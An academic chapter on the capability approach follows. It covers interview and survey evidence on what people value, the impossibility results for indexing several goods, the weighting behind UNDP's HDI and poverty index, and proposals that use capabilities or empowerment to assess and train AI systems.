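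Free answers from richer countries suggest that people in different societies may name the same things. Wolff and de-Shalit (2007), in *Disadvantage*, report interviews with nearly 100 people in Britain and Israel. They looked for people who knew about disadvantage at first hand, such as social workers, doctors, refugees and people without jobs or homes, rather than a random sample. The interviewers asked people what they considered essential before showing them any list. Most of the common answers were about health, a home, paid work, education and a sense of belonging.

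These answers fit under four of Nussbaum's ten headings: bodily health, control over one's environment, affiliation, and senses, imagination and thought. They don't show that people rejected the other six, because people tend to name what they lack or have recently had to worry about. One former soldier said "peace", and others mentioned enough sleep or a school close to home. A surprising number forgot to mention food, and Wolff and de-Shalit sensibly assume that they took it for granted. Most people also take staying alive for granted, which may be why the common answers did not include it, but they are less likely to have taken a relationship with animals and plants for granted.

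### Showing people Nussbaum's list

The interviewers then handed over a card with fourteen items and asked for comments on each. Ten came from Nussbaum. Wolff and de-Shalit had added three that they thought she had neglected: doing good to others, being able to live within the law, and understanding the law. The fourteenth, "complete independence", was a decoy, defined as being able to do exactly as one wishes without relying on anyone's help. If people praised it as readily as everything else, that would show they were just being agreeable.

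Nobody approved of the whole card. Many people rejected the decoy or wanted to reword it, and only a small minority welcomed it. These responses are good evidence that people were thinking about the items, though a card can still draw their attention to things they would not have raised themselves.

Their doubts about Nussbaum's items are therefore worth taking seriously. Most interviewees thought that living in relation to other species was not very important, and a woman who worked with disabled people laughed in embarrassment and called it a luxury. A formerly homeless person disagreed, saying that caring for a dog teaches homeless people to take responsibility. Some wondered how critical reflection on one's life could be essential when so few people seemed able to do it. Several in both countries had doubts about private property, which Nussbaum had made more prominent after talking with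 women in India.

The items added to the card were better received. Most people were enthusiastic about doing good to others, and one explained, "Being human means not only to receive; one wants to give." Two lawyers objected to including living within the law, because many people break the law and live well. But a former prisoner remembered the excitement of paying his fare on the London Underground for the first time. The interviews also led Wolff and de-Shalit to add an item that was not on the card: being able to communicate, including in the local language. A volunteer at a British asylum centre kept returning to it, as did people who worked with immigrants in Israel.

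Nussbaum could fit most of these additions under her existing headings. Giving belongs with affiliation, and a person who cannot speak the local language will find it hard to take part in politics or get a job. But a council that used those headings without the interviews might check whether Ruth receives visitors but not whether she can still do anything for them.

### Pleasure and status

People in the South African interviews also expressed some less lofty wants. The researchers chose which goods and activities to ask about, but people said whether they valued them and gave their own reasons. They liked Coca-Cola mainly because they enjoyed it, and one used it to treat migraine. They wanted good clothes to look smart, attract the opposite sex and gain status. People who played sport wanted to win. People watched television to relax and forget their worries, though a surprising number said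 it was educational.

Clark argues that theorists of capability have paid too little attention to pleasure and other states of mind. Nussbaum has a partial answer, because her list includes pleasant experiences and play, but status is harder for her to accommodate. A government can try to ensure that nobody suffers humiliation, which is part of what she means by affiliation, but it cannot give everyone a higher status than their neighbours, so she has a good reason to leave status off a list of things that every citizen can claim. But this reason concerns justice and could not have come from a survey, so somebody has to decide which of the things people want should count.

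### How six countries arrived at nine dimensions

The most ambitious attempt to let people make their own list is a study of poverty, *Realising poverty in all its dimensions*. Bray, de Laat and colleagues worked with 665 people in poverty, 262 practitioners such as welfare staff, and 164 academics in Bangladesh, Bolivia, France, Tanzania, Britain and the United States. Participants met in groups with others like themselves, and the groups of people in poverty generally met for fourteen hours or more. They used photographs, drawings of the body and card sorting to work out what poverty consists of. People in poverty also belonged to the research teams.

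Each national team merged its groups' answers into one list, and the six lists had 71 dimensions in total. Then 32 representatives met for seven days and agreed on nine that applied in all six countries.

- **The core experience:** suffering in body, mind and heart; struggle and resistance; and disempowerment.
- **Relations with others:** maltreatment by institutions, maltreatment by society, and other people's failure to recognise what those in poverty contribute.
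- **Lack of resources:** too little decent work, insufficient and insecure income, and material and social deprivation.

It is impressive that people in Bangladesh and the United States agreed on so much without being given the list, although they had spent a week trying to agree. Two of the 71 national dimensions did not fit: pollution and natural disasters, from Bangladesh, and beliefs about poverty and witchcraft, from Tanzania. Bray and colleagues treated the environment and cultural beliefs as factors that modify how people experience the nine dimensions. That is a reasonable way to handle local differences, but it leaves the most distinctive parts of the national lists out of the international one.

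Writing for MPPN, a network concerned with measuring poverty, the researchers also attribute the agreement to their focus on people's core experience instead of material deprivations. Experiences do sound more alike than their causes. Under "suffering in body, mind and heart", a person in Bolivia described lying awake wondering how to feed the children, while people in Britain described a system that keeps them waiting in fear and uncertainty. The Bolivian family needs food, whereas the British families may need a benefits office that makes decisions faster. The heading accurately describes both experiences, but a government could not tell from it what to provide.

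The study was also about what is wrong with being poor rather than what makes life good. People with very different ideals can agree that hunger and humiliation are bad. Even the monk, in choosing to own nothing, did not choose to have officials treat him with contempt. The nine dimensions therefore support a list of things to protect people from better than they support a complete account of human flourishing.

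### How much each thing matters

Wolff and de-Shalit also asked their interviewees which items mattered most. People found it easy to name four, five or more, so the interviewers limited them to three. They most often chose six of Nussbaum's headings: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; affiliation; control over one's environment; and senses, imagination and thought. The study was too small to rank the six, and Wolff and de-Shalit claim no statistical significance for it.

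The result also depended on how Wolff and de-Shalit sorted the answers. Many people said "housing", which Nussbaum's list covers under bodily health as shelter. Wolff and de-Shalit thought most of them meant a home, and counted it mainly as control over one's environment. They treated education partly as a route to employment and citizenship, so it supported other headings as well as the one where Nussbaum puts it. These readings are sensible, but sorting the answers differently might have produced a different top six.

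Several interviewees added that the top items were important mainly as preconditions for everything else, rather than as what makes a life meaningful. This fits poorly with Nussbaum's view that the central capabilities have value in themselves. These interviewees had chosen from her list, but for reasons more like those Rawls gave in 1971 for primary goods.

Economists have tried to measure such priorities more exactly. For *What Do People Want?* (2025), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 Americans in online surveys. The surveys drew on 126 aspects of well-being, which the researchers had distilled from more than 2,000. Respondents rated their present level of an aspect from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes in two aspects, such as four more points of one or six more of another.

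Suppose Tomas would choose 2 more points of health over 6 more points of respect from others, but would choose 8 more points of respect over the 2 points of health. If each point of health is worth the same to him over this range, and so is each point of respect, then a point of health is worth between 3 and 4 points of respect. From enough choices like these, researchers can estimate how much people value one more point of each aspect.

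Family well-being, financial security and health were valued most, typically at 5 to 20 times the value of the average aspect. The health of one's children had 67 times the average value, while satisfaction with one's own life had only about twice. Signs of status were in the bottom tenth, along with helping others and benefits to the whole world. This is consistent with what people said in South Africa and Britain, since someone may want good clothes and want to be generous, but give up a little of both for her daughter's health. People may also be reluctant to admit that they care about status. Benjamin and colleagues checked for this and found that how respectable an aspect sounded explained about 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates.

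Priorities differed far more within demographic groups than between them. Older people put more value on physical health, but age made little difference to how much people valued feeling calm or spending time with loved ones. Two neighbours of the same age may disagree more than the average young person and the average old person do. The study covers only one country, so it cannot show whether Americans and Tanzanians have different priorities on average, but it gives reason to doubt that everyone in either country has the same ones.

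People can also differ in these values without having different conceptions of the good. An extra point of something is usually worth more to people who have little of it. If Ruth's hearing improved, she might value further improvement less without having changed her mind about how to live. Benjamin and colleagues therefore distinguish people who value an aspect highly because it is hard for them to get from people who simply care about it more. An official who saw only the estimates could conclude that Ruth simply cares more about hearing than other people do, when she values it highly because she hears poorly.

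Officials can sometimes find the people who are worst off despite disagreement about weights. Wolff explains in *Interview with Jonathan Wolff* (Berges 2006) that people who do badly in one respect often do badly in many others, so the same people may come near the bottom whichever weights we use. This helps identify someone who is ill, friendless and out of work, but it doesn't help compare Ruth and Tomas, who each lack something the other has.

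### When people agree for the wrong reasons

Adaptive preferences could make any of these answers misleading, since deprived people may not name what they have learned to do without. Clark found little sign of this in South Africa, where he thinks the struggle against apartheid had given people clear views about what they had reason to value. The interviewers also compared each person's answers to open and closed questions to look for inconsistencies, but that check would not identify someone like Ruth. Her answers would be consistent if she truthfully left choir practice out of her account of a good life and later said, also truthfully, that she did not miss it.

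People may also agree that something matters but expect very little of it. According to *Core Poverty and Extreme Vulnerability in South Africa*, a survey in three places suggests that some South Africans set very tough standards for counting anyone as poor. We can't tell from the standard alone whether they have lowered their expectations or reserve the word "poor" for the desperate people they see around them.

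Wolff and de-Shalit faced this problem with disabled interviewees, who did not name bodily health among the most important items, although almost everybody else did. One said it was ridiculous to claim that people need a perfect body to have a good life. A doctor might call this view adaptation, and the interviewee might reply that the doctor has never lived in such a body. Wolff and de-Shalit answer that good health does not require a perfect body, and they keep the item. They treat interviews as a conversation in which philosophers examine what people say and people can correct the philosophers. This is more respectful than discounting the interviewee's opinion, but it leaves the final wording of the list to the philosophers.

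Interviews are better at finding faults in a list than at proving it right. If people in several countries are indifferent to an item, its defenders can no longer assume that everyone would accept it, and if people keep mentioning the local language, a list that omits it probably needs revising. But suppose 98 of 100 people in Ruth's town say that company is essential, and the other two are hermits. The council has learned what most residents want, but not that the hermits are badly off. If the hermits' view is reasonable, a metric that ranks them low for lacking company still fails the test of neutrality of ranking.

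In 1982, Rawls denied that even a complete survey of people's shared ends could supply the list that a theory of justice needs. People can also agree on an unjust arrangement. If everyone in a village, including the girls, says that boys need more schooling than girls do, the girls will still have less chance than their brothers of learning to read.

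## Why no single index can respect everyone's priorities

Anyone who combines several goods into one index has to decide how much weight to give each, and people who agree on which goods to include may still disagree about their weights. Economists call this the indexing problem. It affects primary goods as much as capabilities, since both metrics have several components.

Rawls limited the need to weigh primary goods against each other. He put equal liberties and fair opportunities ahead of everything else, so that nobody would have to weigh them against money. In the "simplest form" of his difference principle, he compared people by income and wealth alone. But he also counted powers of office and the social bases of self-respect as primary goods, and a badly paid magistrate has more power but less income than a well-paid plumber.

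In a passage quoted in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006), Rawls argued that we need to weight primary goods only for the least advantaged group, because people in better positions often have more of every good that varies. He proposed setting the weights by asking which combination of goods it would be rational for a representative member of that group to prefer, and admitted that this relied on intuition. Arrow thought that weighing several primary goods against one another was in principle as hard as comparing people's satisfaction, the difficulty that primary goods were supposed to remove.

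Sen acknowledged in 1979 that his own proposal had a "serious" problem of the same kind. He expected people to agree widely enough in their preferences to settle some comparisons, and thought established conventions would have to settle others. Any use of basic capabilities would therefore be "rather culture-dependent, especially in the weighting of different capabilities". But conventions may not settle whether Ruth or Tomas is worse off, even though they live in the same town.

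### A ranking that runs in a circle

Officials might hope to avoid choosing weights by relying on two modest principles that don't seem to favour anyone's way of life, but together these can lead to a contradiction. Under the first, called dominance, a person with more of every listed good than someone else is better off, whatever either of them cares about. Under the second, a person is better off in one situation than in another if she ranks it higher by her own priorities.

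Suppose officials score everyone's health and learning from 0 to 10, so that (8, 2) means 8 for health and 2 for learning. Ana cares more about health, so she judges her own situation by *3 × health + learning*. Ben cares more about learning, so he uses *health + 3 × learning*.

1. Ana with (8, 2) is better off than Ana with (4, 5), because her formula gives 26 for the first and 17 for the second.
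2. Ana with (4, 5) is better off than Ben with (3.9, 4.9), because she has more of both goods.
3. Ben with (3.9, 4.9) is better off than Ben with (8.1, 2.1), because his formula gives 18.6 for the first and 14.4 for the second.
4. Ben with (8.1, 2.1) is better off than Ana with (8, 2), because he has more of both goods.

The ranking has come back to Ana with (8, 2), so she would have to be better off than herself. No index can reproduce this ranking, because its values would have to fall at every step and still end at the number they started from.

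The argument uses only four comparisons, each of which looks harmless. None of them compares Ana's 26 with Ben's 18.6, so the argument does not depend on measuring one person's satisfaction against another's. It also does not assume that officials can rank every pair of people. Ana's and Ben's priorities do not need to differ this much. If they disagree about even one pair of situations, we can usually build a circle by making the gaps in steps 2 and 4 small enough.

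### The general results

Pattanaik and Xu (2007), in *Minimal relativism, dominance, and standard of living comparisons based on functionings*, proved a general version of this conflict. As Tungodden and Vallentyne (2013), in *Liberal Resourcism*, restate it, no ranking of advantage can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- **Weak dominance:** if one person has more of some goods than another person and no less of any, she is at least as well off.
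- **Minimal relativism:** it is possible for one person to be better off with bundle *x* than with bundle *y*, while another is better off with *y* than with *x*. (A bundle is an amount of each good.)
- **Transitivity:** if one person in her situation is at least as well off as a second, and the second is at least as well off as a third, then the first is at least as well off as the third.
- **Continuity:** if someone is better off with *x* than with *y*, she is still better off with *x* after we take a small enough amount of every good from *x* and add a small enough amount of every good to *y*.

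Continuity guarantees that gaps like the 0.1 between Ana and Ben can exist. It rules out the view that the slightest gain in health outweighs any loss of learning. The theorem would not apply to someone who held that view, but few people would want to live by it.

Tungodden and Vallentyne also prove that the conditions still conflict if we weaken both dominance and transitivity. Their weaker dominance condition applies only when one person has more of every good, and their weaker form of transitivity requires only that a chain of comparisons never lead back to its starting point with a definite gain along the way.

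The difficulty also arises outside politics, even when only one person is involved. *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2008) borrows an example about a man choosing a car. He always prefers a car that is both more comfortable and more stylish. When neither car is better on both counts, he cares more about comfort if they are Mercedes and more about style if they are Bentleys. His preferences cannot be both transitive and continuous.

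Fleurbaey's theorem shows how much people must agree to avoid the conflict. He assumes that the index is complete and transitive, and that people's preferences are continuous and convex (roughly, people like a mixture of two bundles at least as much as the worse of them) and always favour more of any good. Officials apply dominance to some set of bundles. Near each bundle in the set there must be another with more of everything and, if the first contains some of every good, another with less of everything. If officials also respect each person's own ranking, then everyone whose ranking they respect must rank all the bundles in that set in the same order, not just agree that more is better.

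### One set of weights for everyone

Officials can always break the circle by imposing weights. If a point of health and a point of learning count equally, Ben at (8.1, 2.1) scores 10.2, Ana at (8, 2) scores 10, Ana at (4, 5) scores 9, and Ben at (3.9, 4.9) scores 8.8. This ranking is complete and respects dominance. But if Ben goes from 3.9 to 8.1 on health and from 4.9 to 2.1 on learning, officials will record a large improvement that he regards as a loss. The metric then fails neutrality of ranking unless his priorities are unreasonable, and nothing suggests they are.

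Rawls proposed using the weights of a representative person, but these don't reflect the priorities of people who aren't representative. Richard Arneson presented this as a dilemma. If an index uses the same weights for everyone, it imposes someone's conception of the good on people who do not share it, which he considered a kind of perfectionism. If it follows each person's own preferences, it seems to become a measure of welfare, which Rawls was trying to avoid.

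A common set of weights could still be the best choice for a particular purpose. A council with one budget may reasonably tell Ben that it has adopted weights most residents accept, but it should not also tell him that he is better off by his own standards.

### Giving up dominance

Tungodden and Vallentyne argue that dominance is less neutral than it looks. In their example, one person has 100 oranges and 1 apple, and another has 99 oranges and no apples. The first cares almost exclusively about apples and the second almost exclusively about oranges. Dominance ranks the first person as better off because she has more of both fruits, although she has very little of what she wants and the other has plenty. The argument is convincing for fruit but harder to accept for health, since a person who says she hardly cares about being ill may have been ill for years.

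Fleurbaey describes an index that respects each person's ranking but drops most of dominance. Officials choose a standard mix of goods, find how many units of it each person would consider exactly as good as what she has, and compare those amounts. If one unit of the mix is one point of health and one of learning, Ana scores each unit as 4. She scores (8, 2) as 26, so she considers it as good as 6.5 units. The table shows the results for this mix and for one with three points of health for each point of learning.

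| Person and situation | Units of the equal mix | Units of the health-heavy mix |
|---|---|---|
| Ana with (8, 2) | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Ben with (3.9, 4.9) | 4.65 | 3.1 |
| Ana with (4, 5) | 4.25 | 1.7 |
| Ben with (8.1, 2.1) | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Neither column contains a circle, and both rank Ana's situations as she would and Ben's as he would. The method also doesn't compare how satisfied they are, so Fleurbaey is right that Arneson's dilemma leaves out a possibility. But Ana with (8, 2) is better off than Ben with (3.9, 4.9) by the equal mix, and worse off by the health-heavy mix. Officials have to choose the mix, and their choice can decide who gets help. Fleurbaey thinks that principles of fairness should guide them, for instance by using an equal share of everything available as the standard. That is a reasonable starting point, though a country that had spent heavily on hospitals would then be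 using a health-heavy mix.

Tungodden and Vallentyne suggest another method, which avoids choosing a mix. Ana's priorities are the same as Ben's but with health and learning swapped, so under this method Ana with (8, 2) and Ben with (2, 8) would count as equally well off. But the method compares two people only when their priorities match in this way, or when a chain of such matches connects them. Tungodden and Vallentyne concede that matches may be rare, which would leave the ranking radically incomplete.

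Both methods also require officials to know what each resident cares about. Tungodden and Vallentyne think officials could infer this from people's choices, but that would understate the loss of someone like Ruth, who has adapted to it.

### Ranking people only where everyone agrees

Sen's remedy, which he calls the "intersection approach", is to rank one person above another only when every weighting under consideration does so. This can rank some pairs that dominance can't. For example, (8, 2) is better than (7, 2.1) by both Ana's and Ben's priorities, though it contains less learning. But they disagree about (8, 2) and (4, 5), so the approach leaves those unranked, even for Ana. This removes steps 1 and 3 from the circle.

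As a result, if Ana moves from (4, 5) to (8, 2), officials cannot say that she has gained, although she is sure that she has. If they add a rule that each person's own priorities settle such questions, the ranking becomes circular again. A partial ranking therefore avoids the contradiction only by ignoring people's views of their own lives whenever others would weigh things differently.

Brun and Tungodden concluded in a working paper, *The indexing impasse* (1998), that the intersection approach cannot solve what they call the "indexing impasse", and they examine the question again in *Non-welfaristic theories of justice* (2004). Unless people have identical preferences, the approach conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. According to Fleurbaey, their argument adds a distributive rule that if one person has more of every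 good than another, a transfer that narrows the gap without removing her lead is an improvement.

Ana and Ben's formulas show how this can go wrong.

| Change | Ana | Ana's score | Ben | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (8, 2) | 26 | (8.5, 3) | 17.5 |
| 0.3 of learning goes from Ben to Ana | (8, 2.3) | 26.3 | (8.5, 2.7) | 16.6 |
| Both move to a situation they prefer | (7, 5.4) | 26.4 | (5, 3.9) | 16.7 |
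| 0.3 of health goes from Ana to Ben | (6.7, 5.4) | 25.5 | (5.3, 3.9) | 17 |

Each transfer goes from someone who has more of both goods to someone who has less, and both people welcome the step between the transfers. Officials who follow the rule and the Pareto principle must therefore approve every step. Yet Ana and Ben both finish worse off by their own priorities than they started, because the first transfer took learning from the person who valued it more and the second took health from the person who valued that more.

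Agreement also becomes rarer as the list gets longer. If people's levels of ten capabilities were unrelated, one person would be ahead on all ten in only 1 in 512 pairs. The real figure will be higher because disadvantages tend to go together. But officials who rely on dominance alone still cannot rank Ruth and Tomas.

### Minimum levels and a limited budget

Nussbaum's thresholds seem to avoid weights, since a surplus in one capability cannot make up for a shortfall in another. If the minimum is 3 for both health and learning, Ana meets both minimums with 4 in health and 5 in learning, but not with 8 in health and 2 in learning. Officials who judge advantage by the minimums would say she is better off in the first case, even though she prefers the second. Nussbaum could fairly answer that the minimums describe what Ana can claim from her government, not how well her life is going, but then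 thresholds do not provide a general measure of who has benefited.

Thresholds also do not settle whose claim to meet first when money is short, and any answer implies weights. Suppose a town has 100,000 to spend. Bringing one person up to the minimum costs 10,000 for health and 4,000 for learning, so the town can help 10 people with their health or 25 with their learning. If it chooses health, it treats one person's health as worth at least as much as two and a half people's learning. If it counts how many people cross a minimum, it gives the two minimums equal weight.

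### The price of a year of life

The best-known index inspired by the capability approach is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to rank countries. It combines measures of a long and healthy life, knowledge and a decent standard of living, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025). Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the lowest and highest values used to turn each of these into a score between 0 and 1.

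- *L* = (life expectancy − 20) ÷ 65
- *E* = the average of (expected years of schooling ÷ 18) and (mean years of schooling ÷ 15)
- *Y* = ln(income per person ÷ 100) ÷ ln(750)

The index is the cube root of *L × E × Y*. The logarithm (ln) makes an extra dollar count for less in a richer country.

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* gives Georgia a score of 0.844 and Costa Rica 0.833. Costa Ricans live 6.3 years longer on average and have about 2,700 dollars more a year, but Georgian adults have had more schooling. If length of life had half the weight, and schooling and income a quarter each, Costa Rica would lead by about 0.856 to 0.843. Someone who cares more about long life than about schooling could reasonably reject the official ranking.

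In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Martin Ravallion asks how much extra income would keep a country's score the same if life expectancy fell by a year. In an imaginary poor country, people live to 55 on average and have 1,000 dollars a year, while in an imaginary rich one they live to 80 and have 60,000. Under the index's present formula, making up for the lost year would take an extra 70 dollars per person in the poor country and almost 6,900 in the rich one.

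Until 2010, UNDP added the three components instead of multiplying them. With the present limits on each component, adding them would put the price of a year of life at about 107 dollars in the poor country and 6,400 in the rich one. Multiplying lowers that price in the poor country and raises it in the rich one. In *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) criticises this effect and finds that the new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return.

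UNDP made the change because, when components are added, a rise in one can always offset an equal fall in another, however low the other already is. Francisco Rodríguez defended the new index by arguing that implied prices were not relevant to it and that calculating them was even "incorrect". Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, points out that Rodríguez also criticised the old index for its constant trade-offs, which makes sense only if trade-offs matter. Rodríguez was right in one respect, since UNDP does not recommend that any government sell a year of life for 70 dollars. But ranking Georgia above Costa Rica requires some rate of exchange between schooling and years of life.

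It is hard even to say what treating every life equally would require. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, Anand objected to the new index, arguing that an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one. The old method met this standard in one sense, since an extra year added the same number of points everywhere. But in dollars, the year was worth 60 times as much in the example's rich country as in its poor one.

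Ravallion recommended a different kind of index from the HDI. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that his index has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but ranks countries less sensibly. The paper then shows how to construct an index without the assumptions that cause either problem. Such an index could avoid results that nearly everyone finds odd, but it could not make one set of weights fit both Ana's and Ben's priorities.

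UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) reports that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, the slowest progress since the index began, apart from the pandemic years. For a country with Georgia's figures, a rise of that size could come from ten more weeks of life expectancy or from about 2 per cent more income. The report also introduces a separate Nature Relationship Index, on which countries with low and very high human development score almost the same, 0.62 and 0.61. Because nature is kept separate, UNDP does not have to decide how much a healthy river counts against a year of school, but readers who want to know which country is doing better overall must decide for themselves.

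### Equal weights in the poverty index

UNDP's other main index measures deprivation household by household. The *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives health, education and standard of living a third of the weight each. Health and education have two indicators each, weighted at 1/6, and standard of living has six, weighted at 1/18. A household's score is the total weight of the indicators on which it is deprived. UNDP's *Technical Note* (2025) sets the poverty line at a score of one third, and multiplies the share of people who are poor by their average score to get a country's value. If 20 per cent of people are poor and their average score is 0.5, the country's value is 0.1.

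By this measure, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in the 108 countries covered are poor, and the number has risen for the first time since the index began in 2010.

Even equal weights imply rates of exchange. The death of a child in the past five years adds 1/6 to a family's score, the same as having no electricity, no clean water and no decent toilet together. Changing the weights can also change who is poor. Suppose nobody in one family has completed six years of school and a child is not attending school. In another family, someone is undernourished, there is no electricity, and the family cooks with wood. The first family scores 6/18 and is poor, while the second scores 5/18 and is not. If health had half the weight and the other two dimensions a quarter each, the first family would score 1/4 and the second 1/3, so only the second would be poor.

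The index also records what people have, whether or not they want it. A religious farming family that refused electricity and cooked with wood would score 2/18, the same as a family that could not afford electricity or a cleaner fuel. The religious family would not count as poor on that score alone. Its children's schooling would not count against it either, because the index only considers attendance up to the age at which children would finish eighth grade.

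The World Bank's multidimensional measure gives a third of the weight each to money, education and basic infrastructure. Anyone whose income is below the poverty line therefore counts as poor on that basis alone. A family that has lost a child and has another who is undernourished, but has enough money, schooling and basic services, is poor by UNDP's index but not by the World Bank's.

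## Proposals to build such measures into AI

UNDP's indices compare countries and households. Some AI researchers have wanted a similar measure of whether an AI system has left a particular person better off. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) report that roughly half of the published frameworks for responsible AI do not mention benefit. They set out to define benefit using Sen's notation and Nussbaum's list.

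### Ten ratings and a life plan

London and Heidari rate a person's access to each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities with a number, so the ten ratings form a point in ten-dimensional space. Another point, *θ*, gives the minimum she is entitled to for each capability. The part of her capability set *Q* that meets all ten minimums is *Q\**, which they call her real freedom. An AI system wrongs her if it leaves *Q\** empty, because she then has no way of living that meets every minimum.

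A separate function, *v*, represents her own values. It scores each way of living by each of her goals, such as career and family, without adding the scores together. One life beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. A life is one of her "maximal life plans" if no life open to her beats it. For each of these plans, a permissible system must leave her an option that is at least as good by her own values.

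An AI system can then benefit someone in three ways.

- **Weak benefit:** it improves her options in some respect, however trivial. London and Heidari's example is a smart speaker that plays music without her having to reach for her phone.
- **More real freedom:** it improves her access to the central capabilities, above all by lifting her over a minimum.
- **A better life by her own lights:** it lets her pursue her considered goals more successfully than she could before.

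London and Heidari do not count weak benefit alone as assistance. Suppose Ruth rates 3 out of 10 for affiliation, where the minimum is 5, and glasses that display speech as text would raise her to 6. The glasses would assist her even though she says she does not miss her choir, because the rating does not depend on what she wants. If Tomas already meets every minimum, an app that organises his father's care assists him only because he values looking after his father. This approach sensibly uses a public list up to the minimums and a person's own values above them. It is also fair to the monk, who lives below the minimum for property but could do otherwise, because London and Heidari would leave him alone.

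The model still contains several judgements about what is good for people, since somebody has to choose the list, rate people's access and set the minimums. London and Heidari say that the entitlements rest on an interest that all people share in forming, pursuing and revising a life plan, not on anyone's conception of the good life. Rawls ascribed the same interest to citizens in 1982, and the woman who wanted to make an irrevocable vow had reason to reject it. The function *v* covers only well-informed, considered values, not everything people want. London and Heidari describe a momentous choice that departs from these values as "a breakdown in agency", but a farming mother who follows the elders without question might see such a choice as obedience.

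London and Heidari avoid weighing one goal against another, which spares them the indexing problem but means their formula misses some real gains in choice. Suppose the best life open to Tomas scores 6 for career and 8 for family, and a scheduling tool opens up another that scores 8 for career and 6 for family, without closing off the first. London and Heidari explain in words that a new way of carrying out a life plan is a form of assistance. Their formula does not count Tomas's new option as assistance, because a new life must beat an old one outright to count, and neither of these beats the other.

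### Auditing what people can do with a system

London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists. They do not intend anyone to program it and automate the checks. Ratti and Graves (2025) put Nussbaum's list to more practical use in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*. They define AI ethics as the study of how AI tools affect the central capabilities, and begin by asking which conversion factors a tool's users need in order to benefit from it.

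The main example is an American algorithm that used patients' past spending on health care to estimate how ill they were. It rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness among people who can get treatment, but getting treatment depends on things like insurance, a stable income and a nearby clinic. The designers in effect assumed that everyone had these.

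Ratti and Graves propose an audit to catch such assumptions, and illustrate it with an imaginary company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to choose the recipients. The developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages relevant to conversion factors, and in-house ethicists or social scientists review those passages and discuss changes with the developers. They might find that the company assumed every patient had a freezer and a microwave, or that it left out scanned records because they had many gaps, even though such records may come from underserved areas.

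Such an audit could reveal faults that a test of average accuracy would miss, but the auditors need to know what they are protecting. Ratti and Graves define the capability for health as the opportunity to exercise personal responsibility in matters of health. Thandi, who makes important decisions with her aunts and uncles, might want a definition that gives the family a larger role. In *Envisioning Communities*, Bondi, Xu and colleagues (2021) would let the people whom a project affects decide which capabilities matter. This is close to Sen's position in his dispute with Nussbaum, but developers must still work out who belongs to the community and what to do when its members disagree.

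The dispute between Rawls and Sen had reached computer science a little earlier. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) pointed out that researchers on fair algorithms often failed to separate the metric from the distributive rule. "Equal predictive accuracy", for example, combines a metric (accuracy) with a rule (equality), and people who argue only about the rule may never ask whether accuracy is the right thing to equalise. Lundgard argued that these researchers usually treated unfairness as a problem of allocating resources, so their approach had the same fault that Sen had found in primary goods.

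Suppose a clinic's software predicts missed appointments equally well for Nadia and Colin, and the clinic sends them the same number of reminders. By both measures, the clinic treats them equally, but only Colin can take the bus there. Lundgard recommends measuring capabilities instead, through a participatory and democratic process. That would show that Nadia can't take the bus, but the participants would also have to agree on what patients should be able to do.

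### Empowerment, or options counted in bits

All these proposals are for people who design or inspect AI systems. Empowerment is a quantity that a system can be trained to maximise. The idea is that an assistant can help someone without knowing her goals, by increasing her control over what happens next. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, give the standard definition, which dates from 2005. In slightly simpler notation, it is

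*empowerment = max I(A; S′ | s)*

Here *s* is the present state of the world, *A* is the person's next few actions, and *S′* is the state that follows them. *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much one could learn about *S′* by knowing *A*. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose her actions. Suppose Ruth can ask a driver to take her to church or to her grandchildren, but he decides by tossing a coin, whatever she says. She may arrive at either place, but her request carries no information about where she will go, so her empowerment on this choice is zero.

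If the driver always obeys, the world is deterministic, meaning that each series of actions has exactly one outcome. Mutual information equals the uncertainty about *S′* minus the uncertainty that remains once we know *A*, which in this case is zero. The uncertainty about *S′* is greatest when all the outcomes she can reach are equally likely. She can make them so by picking one series of actions for each outcome and choosing among these with equal probability. With *N* reachable outcomes, her empowerment is therefore log₂ *N*. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) states this result, and *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) outlines the proof.

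Taking the logarithm preserves the order, so in such a world empowerment ranks people exactly as the counting rule of Pattanaik and Xu does. A prisoner who can wash his shirt with any of three brands of powder has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Ruth, choosing between church and her grandchildren, has log₂ 2, or 1 bit.

A designer can avoid this result by describing the world so that all three clean shirts count as the same state. Salge and colleagues note that the score depends on how many states the agent's sensors can distinguish. If an assistant records only where Ruth is, an evening of silence at home and an evening at home on the telephone to a friend count as the same state, and a tool that made the call possible would add nothing to her score. The formula contains no list of valuable functionings, but whoever decides what the sensors distinguish makes some of the same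 decisions as someone writing such a list.

### Assistants that do not ask what people want

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained early assistants of this kind. The assistant does not know the person's goal but helps them reach it. People who succeeded took somewhat longer to do so.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to harder tasks. It replaced the maximum in the formula with "effective empowerment", the information that a person's actions carry given how she actually behaves, summed over time with less weight on the distant future. In one test, a simulated person crossed a grid to reach a goal while the assistant moved blocks. With two blocks, the new method did about as well as the old one. With more blocks, it did much better, and the old method did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

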